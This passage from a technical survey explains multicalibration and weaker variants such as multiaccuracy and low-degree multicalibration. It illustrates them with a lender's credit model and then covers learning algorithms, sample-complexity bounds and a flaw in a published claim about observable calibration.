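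The definition allows groups of any size, but the theorems about learning assume that each group makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. A learner that draws 10,000 labelled cases at random sees about ten members of a group with a share of 0.001, and ten outcomes are too few to distinguish a true rate of 30 percent from one of 40 percent. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) restates the definition with a minimum group size and uses one number for all its limits. When that number is 0.05, the definition ignores groups below 5 percent of the population, excludes up to 5 percent of every other group and allows a gap of 0.05.

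### Multiaccuracy

Multicalibration is expensive to achieve, so researchers have defined several weaker conditions. The weakest is multiaccuracy, which requires accuracy in expectation on every group:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim S}[\,f(i) - p^*(i)\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } S \in C .$$

An $\alpha$-multicalibrated predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance $2\alpha$, by the bound proved earlier for a single population. Multiaccuracy does not guarantee anything about individual confidence values. The predictor in the following example is exactly multiaccurate on urban and rural applicants.

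| Applicants | People | Confidence value | Expected repayments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Urban | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Rural | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rural | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The average prediction is 0.75 for urban applicants and 0.25 for rural ones, and both averages match the groups' actual repayment rates. But at every confidence value, half of the applicants repay, so the values contain no information about repayment. A lender who ignored the predictor and guessed that urban applicants repay and rural ones default would be right 75 percent of the time.

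Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, prove that there may be no way to extract anything useful from an exactly multiaccurate $f$ if the best rule in the collection is right only 75 percent of the time. Above that, $f$ is useful for prediction. For example, if a rule in the collection is right 90 percent of the time, then predicting label 1 whenever $f$ is above 0.5 is right at least 80 percent of the time.

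### Multiaccuracy with overall calibration

Calibrated multiaccuracy is multiaccuracy plus calibration on the population as a whole, which Casacuberta and colleagues express as $\mathrm{ECE} \le \alpha$. Calibration is easy to add, because standard software can recalibrate a multiaccurate predictor, and it removes the loss in the previous example. If multiaccuracy and calibration both hold exactly, and some rule in the collection is right 90 percent of the time, then the rule that compares $f$ with 0.5 is too.

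The classifier can still be miscalibrated within each group. Suppose there are 200 urban and 200 rural applicants, and the classifier assigns 0.3 to half of each group and 0.7 to the other half. The true repayment rates are 0.1 and 0.9 for the urban halves and 0.5 for both rural halves. Over the whole population, the rates match the predictions of 0.3 and 0.7, and the average prediction of 0.5 is correct for each group. But within each group, both confidence values are off by 0.2. A rural applicant with the value 0.3 is refused a loan although she is as likely to repay as a rural applicant with 0.7.

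### Low-degree multicalibration

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, fill the space between multiaccuracy and multicalibration with a ladder of conditions. Let $\mu_S$ be the group's share of the whole population. A predictor is multicalibrated to degree $k$ if

$$\mu_S\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim S}\bigl[\, f(i)^{\,j}\,\bigl(p^*(i) - f(i)\bigr)\bigr]\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for } j = 0, 1, \dots, k-1$$

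and every $S$ in $C$. Degree 1 is multiaccuracy, with each group's error multiplied by its share. Degree 2 adds a test that gives more weight to people with high predictions.

The second test already prevents overconfidence within a group. If both tests are exact on $S$, the averages of $f$ and $p^*$ agree, and so do the averages of $f p^*$ and $f^2$. It follows that

$$0 \le \mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[(p^* - f)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[(p^*)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[f^2\bigr] ,$$

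so the predictions vary no more within the group than the true probabilities do. If every rural applicant has a true probability of 0.5, the predictor may not give some of them 0.3 and others 0.7. On the rural group, the second test gives an average of $-0.04$, or $-0.02$ after multiplying by the group's share.

A low degree reduces precision at single values. Suppose a predictor gives 0.3 to a quarter of a group, 0.5 to half of it and 0.7 to the last quarter, and the true rates are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Every value is off by 0.1, but the errors cancel in both tests. The test for degree 3 detects them, but its result is only 0.002 even if the group is the whole population. Because the group can be the whole population, the example also shows that degree 2 does not imply calibrated multiaccuracy. The example of urban and rural applicants shows that calibrated multiaccuracy does not imply degree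 2 either.

The reduction in data needed is largest when there are many labels, since the data needed for full multicalibration grows exponentially with the number of labels. Smooth multicalibration is a stronger requirement than any of the degrees. It applies the Lipschitz tests of smooth calibration error to each group and has the same robustness to small changes in the predictions.

### Versions without an excluded fraction

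Two other versions keep the separate treatment of confidence values but drop the excluded fraction. One bounds the error in each bin $b$ of neighbouring values:

$$\mu_S\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim S}\bigl[\,\mathbf{1}\{f(i) \in b\}\,\bigl(f(i) - p^*(i)\bigr)\bigr]\,\Bigr| \le \alpha .$$

*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) uses this form, which allows an error of $\alpha$ in every bin at once, so the total over 40 bins may reach $40\alpha$. In *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, a bound of 0.000625 on each of 40 bins guarantees smooth multicalibration with a tolerance of 0.05.

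The other version adds up the errors. Let $s_{S,v}$ be the share of the group's members with the value $v$, and $r_{S,v}$ their average true probability. The group-weighted ECE must satisfy

$$\mu_S \sum_v s_{S,v}\,\bigl| v - r_{S,v} \bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } S \in C .$$

This has become the standard form for comparing algorithms. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* lists six earlier guarantees and converts them all to this form. Of these, only the original, from 2018, has an excluded fraction and a minimum group size.

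The definition changed mostly for convenience. Multiplying each error by the share of people it affects means that tiny level sets and groups contribute almost nothing, so the definition needs no rule to exempt them. Gopalan and colleagues note in a footnote to their 2022 paper that the absolute form avoids "many of the hassles of dealing with conditional expectations", and that one can convert between the forms by adjusting $\alpha$.

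The adjustment is large, however. Dwork and colleagues prove that a bound of $\varepsilon$ on the averaged error implies their version of the 2018 definition with $\alpha = \varepsilon^{1/3}$. If a group makes up at least $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ of the population, dividing the averaged error by the group's share gives an ECE of at most $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ within the group. By the earlier conversion from ECE, the group's alpha is then at most the square root of this, $\varepsilon^{1/3}$. To guarantee an alpha of 0.05 this way for groups that make up at least 5 percent of the population, the averaged error must be at most 0.000125. Converting in the other direction loses only a constant factor.

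### What a small group loses

The lender's model shows how much the weighting matters. In the first four rows of the table, each error is multiplied by the group's share of all applicants.

| Measure | All applicants | Group $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy error | 0.0005 | 0.014 |
| Degree-2 error | 0.0077 | 0.014 |
| Largest error in one bin | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Group-weighted ECE | 0.0465 | 0.016 |
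| Smallest alpha | 0.05 | 0.30 |

ECE within $G$ is 0.16, more than three times the ECE for all applicants. But $G$ contains only a tenth of the applicants, so its group-weighted ECE is lower than the population's, and adding $G$ to $C$ would not change the model's score.

A group's weighted error cannot exceed its share of the population, so a bound of 0.01 gives no protection to a group of 1 percent. The predictor could assign 1 to all its members when their true probability is 0 and still meet the bound. Haghtalab and colleagues remark that the weighted and conditional definitions are equivalent for groups with a constant share of the population. This is correct, but that assumption is least useful for small minorities.

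They also give an algorithm for a compromise, in which the tolerance shrinks with the square root of the group's share. Dividing each tolerance by the share gives the largest error that it permits inside a group:

| Group's share | Fixed tolerance, 0.01 | Square root, $0.01\sqrt{\mu_S}$ | Proportional, $0.01\,\mu_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

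The square root is statistically justified because chance errors in an observed rate shrink with the square root of the number of cases. Two practical measures use the same idea. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) divides each group's error by a measure of its noise and reports the worst group. *MCGrad* (2025), which describes a method for very large systems, measures the noise by the square root of the population average of $f(1-f)$, with non-members of the group counted as zero. This noise is 0.095 for $G$ and 0.42 for all applicants. Dividing the largest error over any interval of confidence values by the noise gives about 0.16 for $G$ and 0.04 for all applicants, so on this scale $G$ is clearly the group that needs attention.

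A noise-based scale is well suited to finding errors that can be proved from the data, but less suited to guaranteeing anything for members of a small group, because it tolerates larger errors in smaller groups. The 2018 definition gives the same guarantee for every group in $C$, but to do so it excludes the smallest groups from $C$.

### Swap and strict multicalibration

Group-weighted ECE takes one group at a time and adds up its errors over all confidence values. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, define a stronger condition, swap multicalibration, that picks the worst group separately at each value. For groups, the condition is

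$$\sum_v \max_{S \in C}\; \mu_S\, s_{S,v}\,\bigl| v - r_{S,v} \bigr| \le \alpha .$$

An example adapted from Dwork and colleagues shows that the two differ. It has 10,000 people in 100 rows of 100. In row $k$, the first $k$ people are certain to have label 1 and the rest are certain to have label 0, and the predictor gives everyone in the row $k/100$. The predictor is perfectly calibrated overall. The collection $C$ contains one group per row, made up of the people in that row with label 1. On each group, the predictor is miscalibrated at only one confidence value, and the weighted error is at most 0.0025. But at nearly every value it is miscalibrated on some group, and the swap error is about 0.167.

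Each of these groups makes up at most 1 percent of the population. Under the 2018 definition, a collection that included them would reveal the problem, because every member of group $k$ has a true probability of 1 and a prediction of $k/100$. A minimum group size above 1 percent would exclude these groups, and the problem would again go undetected.

The swap version is only slightly harder to achieve in practice. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold observe that the original multicalibration algorithm already achieves it, since it checks each predicted value in turn for a group with a large error. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a predictor has an averaged error of 0.001, rounding its predictions to multiples of 0.1 yields a predictor that satisfies their strict version with an error of at most 0.061. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* proves that the swap error can also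 be easier to estimate. In some cases where estimating it is feasible, estimating the ordinary error of a given predictor is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to exist.

Strict multicalibration, as Dwork and colleagues define it, is essentially the same condition as swap multicalibration when $C$ consists of groups. The form closest to the 2018 definition excludes some confidence values, which together may cover at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population. At every remaining value $v$, the true rate in each group that makes up at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the level set must be within $\varepsilon$ of $v$. The same list of values to distrust would therefore apply to every group.

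But this form again measures the excluded share over the whole population. If the lender sets aside the value 0.9, which covers 5 percent of applicants, $G$ has a gap of only 0.02 at its one remaining value. The model passes the strict version at 0.05 even though its smallest alpha on $G$ is 0.30. The strict version is stronger because all groups share one set of excluded values, but it no longer limits how much of a single group may be excluded.

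### Multicalibration as a fairness condition

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration as a remedy for discrimination that arises while an algorithm learns from data. The lender described earlier, who gives every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average score, may do so because improving predictions for other people is more profitable. If the records are good enough for a simple rule to identify the creditworthy members, those members form a group in $C$, and multicalibration prevents the lender from treating them as average.

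They add that this protection does not conflict with accuracy. For any set of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has an expected squared distance from $p^*$ less than $6\alpha$ above that of the best predictor in the set. The bound is informative only for small $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ it allows an extra 0.3, but predicting 0.5 for everyone already keeps the expected squared distance to at most 0.25.

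Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge limits to using $p^*$ as the standard of fair treatment. A community that received few loans in the past supplies few examples to learn from. If the records show only that a person belongs to the community, no rule can identify its creditworthy members. Even perfect knowledge of $p^*$ may not ensure fair treatment, because past discrimination may cause people to earn less and so repay less often. Some researchers therefore prefer to correct for past discrimination by equalising error rates between groups, but calibration generally makes this impossible when base rates differ.

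Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that the right condition depends on the case. Tay-Sachs disease, an inherited disorder, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic risks should not lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalise error rates, nor should it base them on ancestry alone. Multicalibration requires the company to look for accurate predictions within both populations, even if more Ashkenazi customers then receive false alarms. The example is convincing because the difference in risk is biological and customers want to know their risk. Loans are a harder case, since a low $p^*$ may result from unfair treatment, which an accurate score can prolong. For such cases, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest studying how to combine the two approaches by applying a correction for past injustice to a predictor that is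 already multicalibrated.

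## Learning an alpha-calibrated predictor from data

To learn from a finite sample, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a version of multicalibration that groups nearby confidence values into bins.

### Bins in place of single values

Choose a width $\lambda$ that divides 1 evenly, and cut the interval from 0 to 1 into $1/\lambda$ bins. With $\lambda = 0.2$ there are five bins, centred at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A value on an edge belongs to the upper bin, so 0.6 falls in the bin centred at 0.7. For a group $S$ and a bin $b$, let $S_b$ be the members of $S$ whose confidence value lies in $b$. A predictor $f$ is $(\alpha, \lambda)$-multicalibrated on a collection $C$ if

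$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim S_b}[\,f(i) - p^*(i)\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever } |S_b| \ge \alpha\lambda|S| ,$$

for every $S$ in $C$ and every bin. Bins that hold less than a share $\alpha\lambda$ of the group are exempt. In the original definition the choice of $S'$ may depend on the unknown $p^*$, but here anyone who has the predictions can list the exempt bins.

The condition concerns the average prediction in a bin, so errors at different predicted values within the bin can cancel. To prevent this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues replace each prediction with the average prediction over everyone in its bin. They prove that if $f$ is $(\alpha,\lambda)$-multicalibrated, then the resulting predictor $f^\lambda$ is $(\alpha+\lambda)$-multicalibrated in the original sense.

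For the proof, take any group $S$ and leave out its members in exempt bins. There are at most $1/\lambda$ such bins, each with fewer than $\alpha\lambda|S|$ members, so $S'$ leaves out less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the group. For any other bin, let $m_S$ be the group's average prediction before the averaging step, $r_S$ its average true probability, and $m$ the new common value. Then

$$|m - r_S| \;\le\; |m - m_S| + |m_S - r_S| \;\le\; \lambda + \alpha ,$$

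because $m$ and $m_S$ both lie in a bin of width $\lambda$. If $S$ is the whole population, $m = m_S$ and averaging costs nothing. The extra $\lambda$ arises because everyone in a bin must share one value, while the groups in $C$ may have different average predictions there.

At a given $\alpha$, the binned condition on $f$ can be stricter than the original definition, because the original lets one level set use up the whole exclusion, while the binned version allows each bin only a share $\lambda$ of it. Under the original definition, the lender's model has a smallest alpha of 0.05, reached by excluding its 50 badly scored applicants. With $\lambda = 0.2$, each of the model's five values has its own bin, and the bin holding those 50 people is exempt only if $50 < 200\alpha$, or $\alpha > 0.25$. The gap in that bin is 0.30, which is too large to pass without the exemption when $\alpha$ is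 0.25 or less, so the model passes only for $\alpha$ above 0.25.

Wide bins have the opposite effect. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the three highest values share a bin, where the underestimate at 0.7 offsets part of the overestimates at 0.5 and 0.9. The average error is 0.029 in that bin and 0.025 in the other, so the model passes at $\alpha = 0.03$.

### Correcting one bin at a time

The learning algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts by giving everyone the value 0.5, and then repeats a simple correction:

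1. Take a group $S$ in $C$ and a bin $b$ that is not exempt, and compute the average prediction over $S_b$.
2. Compare it with an estimate of the true rate in $S_b$.
3. If the two differ too much, add the difference to the value of everyone in $S_b$, cutting off at 0 and 1.
4. When a full pass through all groups and bins produces no correction, replace the values in each bin by their average and stop.

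The estimates come from what the paper calls a guess-and-check oracle. The algorithm submits its average prediction as a guess. If the guess is off by less than $\alpha/2$, the oracle only confirms it. If it is off by more than $\alpha$, the oracle returns an estimate of the true rate that is accurate to within $\alpha/4$. If the error is between $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$, the oracle may do either. Once the oracle has confirmed every guess in a full pass, no average error exceeds $\alpha$, and the binned condition holds.

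It isn't obvious that such a pass ever comes, since a correction for one group may spoil the calibration of another group that overlaps it. The proof tracks the total squared error, the sum of $(p^*(i) - f(i))^2$ over the population. Suppose the average of $p^* - f$ over $S_b$ is $\nu$, and the algorithm adds $\delta = \nu + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the oracle's error. The squared error then falls by

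$$|S_b|\,(2\nu\delta - \delta^2) \;=\; |S_b|\,(\nu^2 - \eta^2) \;\ge\; \tfrac{3}{16}\,\alpha^2\,|S_b| ,$$

because $|\nu| \ge \alpha/2$ and $|\eta| \le \alpha/4$. Cutting off at 0 and 1 can only reduce the error further. So each correction brings the predictions as a whole closer to $p^*$, whatever it does to other groups.

If the population has $N$ members and every group holds at least a share $\gamma$ of them, then $|S_b| \ge \alpha\lambda\gamma N$. The initial squared error is at most $N/4$, so the algorithm makes at most

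$$\frac{4}{3\,\alpha^3\lambda\gamma}$$

corrections. For $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ this is about 530,000, a worst case in which every correction is as small as possible and affects the smallest possible bin. The number of groups does not appear in the bound, although it does affect how long each pass takes.

The corrections also describe the finished predictor. To score a new applicant, we go through them in order, adding $\delta$ whenever the applicant belongs to $S$ and the current value lies in $b$. The predictor's size therefore depends on the number of corrections and how hard it is to recognise the groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that a reasonably small multicalibrated predictor exists for any $p^*$, however complicated.

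### One correction to the lender's model

The algorithm can also start from an existing model, such as the lender's. Suppose the whole population is the only group, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.2$, and an idealised oracle has access to the true rates and reports only errors above $\alpha$. The group of 50 applicants with a prediction of 0.9 is larger than the exemption limit of 10 people, and its gap of 0.30 between the predicted and true rates is the only one above 0.05. The oracle returns 0.60, and the algorithm changes all 50 predictions from 0.9 to 0.6.

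| People | True rate | Original value | After the correction | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 250 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Total squared error | | 5.665 | 1.165 | 1.965 |

The correction lowers the squared error by $50 \times 0.3^2 = 4.5$. The 50 applicants now share a bin with the 200 at 0.7. The average prediction in this bin is 0.68 and the true rate is 0.72, a gap of 0.04, so the algorithm makes no further correction. (A real oracle might also have reported the gaps of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 at the middle three values.)

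The averaging step gives all 250 people in the bin a prediction of 0.68. The smallest alpha for the whole population is now 0.04. But the predictions for the 50 applicants, which were exact before averaging, are now off by 0.08, more than $\alpha$. On group $G$, which contains these applicants, the correction lowers the smallest alpha from 0.30 to 0.02, and the averaging then raises it to 0.08. The theorem allows this, since its bound is only $\alpha + \lambda = 0.25$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the values 0.6 and 0.7 would have stayed in separate bins, but narrower bins hold fewer people, so their rates take more data to estimate.

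### The effect on accuracy

Because every correction lowers the squared error, a developer who starts from an accurate model loses accuracy only in the averaging step. Within a bin, averaging raises the mean squared error by

$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, p^*) - \mathrm{Var}(f) \;\le\; 2 \cdot \frac{\lambda}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \;=\; \frac{\lambda}{2} ,$$

since the standard deviation is at most $\lambda/2$ for values in one bin and at most $1/2$ for probabilities. In the lender's merged bin the actual increase is $0.8/250 = 0.0032$ per person, far below the bound of 0.1.

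Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove their accuracy result by a different route, which also works for a whole set of competing predictors. For each competitor $h$, they add new groups to $C$, one for each bin of $h$'s values. If $f$ is $\alpha$-calibrated on these groups, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(h - p^*)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - p^*)^2\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - h)^2\bigr] - (4\alpha + \lambda) .$$

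The farther calibration moves the predictions from $h$, the more it must have reduced their squared error. With $\alpha = \lambda = 0.01$, for example, a mean squared change of 0.09 guarantees a reduction of at least 0.04. The bound of $6\alpha$ on the loss relative to the best competitor follows from this inequality, with some allowance for small bins.

### Why the same data cannot simply serve twice

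In practice, the oracle must estimate true rates from a sample. This is straightforward for multiaccuracy because the groups are known in advance. A sample of order $\log|C|/(\alpha^2\gamma)$ makes the observed rates accurate in every group at once, and the learner can reuse it any number of times.

Multicalibration also depends on the sets $S_b$, which change with the predictor, and the predictor depends on earlier answers from the same sample. Suppose everyone has a true probability of 0.5, but 14 of the 20 sampled members of some group happen to be positive. The algorithm then changes its prediction for the group to 0.7. If it checks this prediction on the same sample, it finds a rate of exactly 0.7 and doesn't detect the error.

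Drawing a new sample for every correction avoids the problem, but with $\lambda = \alpha$ it takes about $\log|C|/(\alpha^8\gamma^2)$ examples in total. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data. The oracle adds random noise to its computations so that its answers hardly depend on any one person in the sample. Such answers cannot closely fit chance patterns in the sample, so they also hold for the population. The guess-and-check format limits how much data this takes, because the requirement grows with the number of corrections but only logarithmically with the number of confirmations. About $\log|C|/(\alpha^{11/2}\gamma^{3/2})$ examples are enough. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, that is some 5,700 times fewer than with fresh samples, ignoring constants.

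### Finding a miscalibrated group

Each pass checks every group in $C$, which is slow if $C$ contains the 63 million conjunctions of four attributes mentioned earlier. A faster search has to exploit structure in the groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the search amounts to a known problem, weak agnostic learning.

Each group in $C$ corresponds to a function that is $+1$ for members and $-1$ for everyone else. Each person in a sample has a label between $-1$ and $1$, and the correlation of a function with the labels is the average of their product. If some group's function has a correlation above $\rho$, a weak agnostic learner must return a function with a correlation above a smaller number $\tau$. The returned function need not represent a group in $C$. The learner is called agnostic because it assumes nothing about where the labels come from.

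To look for errors in a bin, the algorithm first calibrates the bin on the whole population. It then labels each person in the bin with half the difference between the confidence value and the outcome, and everyone else with 0. If predictions in the bin are too high for a large enough group, that group correlates with the labels, and if they are too low, it correlates with the negatives of the labels. The function the learner returns then shows which predictions to lower and which to raise.

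In the earlier example, a predictor gives everyone 0.5, but the true rate is 0.3 for young women and old men and 0.7 for old women and young men. The group of young women has a correlation of 0.05 with the labels. A learner might instead return the function that is $+1$ for young women and old men and $-1$ for everyone else, which has a correlation of 0.1. Subtracting 0.2 times this function from the predictions makes them exact for all four combinations of age and sex, even if $C$ contains no group that combines young women with old men.

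Conversely, an algorithm that learns multicalibrated predictors for $C$ yields a weak agnostic learner for $C$. Researchers consider agnostic learning very hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time of any multicalibration algorithm that works for every collection must grow at least as a fixed power of $|C|$. The hardness comes from the search alone, since the number of examples needed grows only with $\log|C|$.

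### Groups that do not overlap

None of this is necessary when the groups are disjoint, because nobody can then receive conflicting values from two groups. In that case, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez run uniform-mass binning once in each group. This earlier calibration method uses bins that hold equal numbers of cases.

Each bin holds the same number of calibration cases, which makes every rate about equally reliable. With 2,900 cases and ten bins, each rate is computed from 290 cases and has a standard error of at most 0.03. Bins of equal width would be simpler, but Gupta and colleagues point out that some of them may contain hardly any calibration cases.

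Uniform-mass binning uses the same data to place the bin edges and compute the rates. Earlier analyses avoided this by splitting the sample. Gupta and Ramdas prove that the double use is harmless here because, given the edges, the cases between two neighbouring edges are still independent random draws from that range of scores. The edges depend only on the scores, whereas the bins in the general algorithm depend on earlier outcomes. Splitting also wastes data. On the credit-card dataset, it reduced the share of test cases with an estimated gap of at most 0.05 from 79 to about 63 percent.

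Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez give a sufficient sample size of order $|C|/(\alpha^2\lambda\gamma)$, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is 72,000 for three equally large groups and $\alpha = \lambda = 0.05$, compared with 74 million for the general algorithm. The factor $|C|$ also looks avoidable, because a sample with enough cases from the smallest group also has enough from the others.

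Overlapping groups can be split into disjoint cells, one for each combination of memberships. Ten groups may produce 1,024 cells, so this approach is practical only for a handful of groups.

### How many examples learning takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts the 2018 bound of $\log|C|/(\alpha^{11/2}\gamma^{3/2})$ into one for a group-weighted ECE of at most $\varepsilon$ by setting both $\alpha$ and the minimum group size $\gamma$ to about $\varepsilon$. A group smaller than $\gamma$ cannot have a weighted error above $\gamma$, so the ECE condition then covers groups of every size. Because the two exponents add up to 7, the algorithm needs about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ examples. If $\gamma$ stays fixed, the exponent is only $11/2$.

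The same paper determines the best possible sample complexity, about $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Plain calibration takes only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, because the learner can estimate the base rate and predict it for everyone. About $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples are also enough for a fixed number of groups, since the learner can estimate one rate for each cell. The $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate applies once the number of groups grows at least as fast as a certain power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

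A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose a predictor uses $m$ different values. Rounding to $m$ values adds an error of about $1/m$. With $n$ examples, each value has about $n/m$ of them, so chance adds an error of about $\sqrt{m/n}$. The two errors are equal when $m = n^{1/3}$, and the error is then about $n^{-1/3}$. For the lower bound, the paper constructs about $1/\varepsilon$ kinds of people and a small collection of groups such that any multicalibrated predictor must be close to the true probability for each kind. A learner needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples to estimate each of these probabilities to within about $\varepsilon$, or about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples in total.

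The algorithm behind this result goes through the examples one at a time and updates its prediction rule after each. To score a new applicant, it picks one of the saved rules at random, so two applicants with identical records may receive different values. Noarov and Roth (2026) object in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that this randomness complicates auditing and fits badly with the idea of a trustworthy prediction. The best earlier method that always gives the same record the same value needed about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ examples.

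Making the random choices once and keeping them can break calibration, as an example from Noarov and Roth shows. Half of all applicants have record A and never repay, and the other half have record B and always repay. A random predictor gives record A the value 1/3 with probability 2/3 and the value 2/3 otherwise. It gives record B the value 2/3 with probability 2/3 and the value 1/3 otherwise. This predictor is calibrated, because a third of the applicants who receive 1/3 repay, as do two thirds of those who receive 2/3. But if each record keeps one of the two values permanently, ECE is at least 1/6.

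The problem arises only for records that many people share, and for those there is enough data to estimate the true rate accurately. Noarov and Roth therefore compute a confidence interval for each record, which is narrower the more common the record is, and restrict the random predictor to values close to that interval. Fixing the random choices afterwards does little harm, because the possible values for common records hardly differ and each rare record affects few people. The resulting predictor is deterministic, and learning it takes only about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples.

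Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker condition and takes fewer examples to learn. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, prove that about $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ examples are needed if the predictor may be random. Their method rounds each value at random to one of its two neighbours on a grid, with probabilities that keep its average unchanged. With a suitable grid, most rounding errors cancel between neighbouring values, so the total error is about $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$. Deterministic predictors need about $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ examples, so randomness reduces the amount of data needed, which it does not do for full multicalibration.

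| Goal | Growth of the sample | At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Factor when $\varepsilon$ halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 400 | 4 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random predictor | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | 1,800 | 5.7 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ | 2,900 | 6.3 |
| Multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8,000 | 8 |
| Multicalibration with the 2018 algorithm | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | 1.28 billion | 128 |

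The numbers leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only their ratios are informative, and even those are rough. A model that must predict more than a single probability needs still more examples. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show that predicting $k$ linked quantities, each defined in terms of the previous ones, takes about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ examples when $k$ is at least 2. A hospital that predicts the mean, variance and skewness of the lengths of patients' stays would need about $\varepsilon^{-5}$ examples.

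The algorithms that attain $\varepsilon^{-3}$ with the fewest examples go through the groups one by one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* instead calls a search routine that takes a list of people with positive and negative weights and returns the group that fits the weights best. This method needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension of $C$, a measure of its richness that is at most $\log_2|C|$. A learner that can list all the groups needs only about $\varepsilon^{-3} + d\varepsilon^{-2}$. For the 63 million conjunctions, $d$ is at most 25, so at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the formulas give at most 200,000 examples with the search routine and 18,000 with listing. The paper proves that learners restricted to a reasonable number of such searches need the extra data when $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$.

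Progress since 2018 is smaller for alpha-calibration as originally defined. By the conversions in the previous sections, guaranteeing a given $\alpha$ on every group with a share of at least $\gamma$ requires a group-weighted ECE of $\varepsilon = \alpha^2\gamma$. At the optimal rate, this takes about $\alpha^{-6}\gamma^{-3}$ examples, which is more than the 2018 bound. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and the 63 million conjunctions, it is about 64 billion examples, compared with about 8 billion for the 2018 bound. The conversion is very loose, so the newer algorithms may do much better on the original definition than this calculation suggests.

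## Checking alpha-calibration on a finite sample

Alpha-calibration compares confidence values with true probabilities, which nobody can observe. A check on a real predictor can use only the outcomes, each 0 or 1, of a limited number of cases.

### Outcomes in place of true probabilities

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a predictor observably $\alpha$-calibrated on $S$ if it meets the definition with each person's outcome $o(i)$ in place of $p^*(i)$. For every $v$,

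$$\Bigl|\, \mathbb{E}_{i \sim S_v \cap S'} \bigl[ f(i) - o(i) \bigr] \Bigr| \le \alpha ,$$

where $S'$ again keeps at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of $S$. Their Claim 2.3 connects the two properties. Let the outcomes be independent draws with probabilities $p^*$, choose a failure probability $\xi$, and take any $\alpha > \sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)/(2|S|)}$. According to the claim, a predictor that is $\alpha$-calibrated on $S$ is then observably $2\alpha$-calibrated with probability at least $1-\xi$. For 10,000 people and $\xi = 0.05$, $\alpha$ only has to exceed 0.0122.

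The claim is false as stated. Suppose a predictor gives each of 10,000 people a different prediction between 0.4 and 0.6, equal to that person's true probability. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, so by the claim it should almost always be observably 0.025-calibrated. But each level set contains only one person, whose outcome of 0 or 1 is at least 0.4 away from the prediction, so $S'$ cannot include anyone at a tolerance below 0.4. If the predictions are evenly spaced, the smallest observable alpha is about 0.49.

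The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of $n$ independent outcomes exceeds its expected value by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting $n = |S|$ gives the condition in the claim, so the proof covers a single average over all of $S$, but calibration involves a separate average for each level set $S_v$. A footnote in the same paper adds the missing condition that $S_v$ must be "sufficiently large" and the outcomes sufficiently independent.

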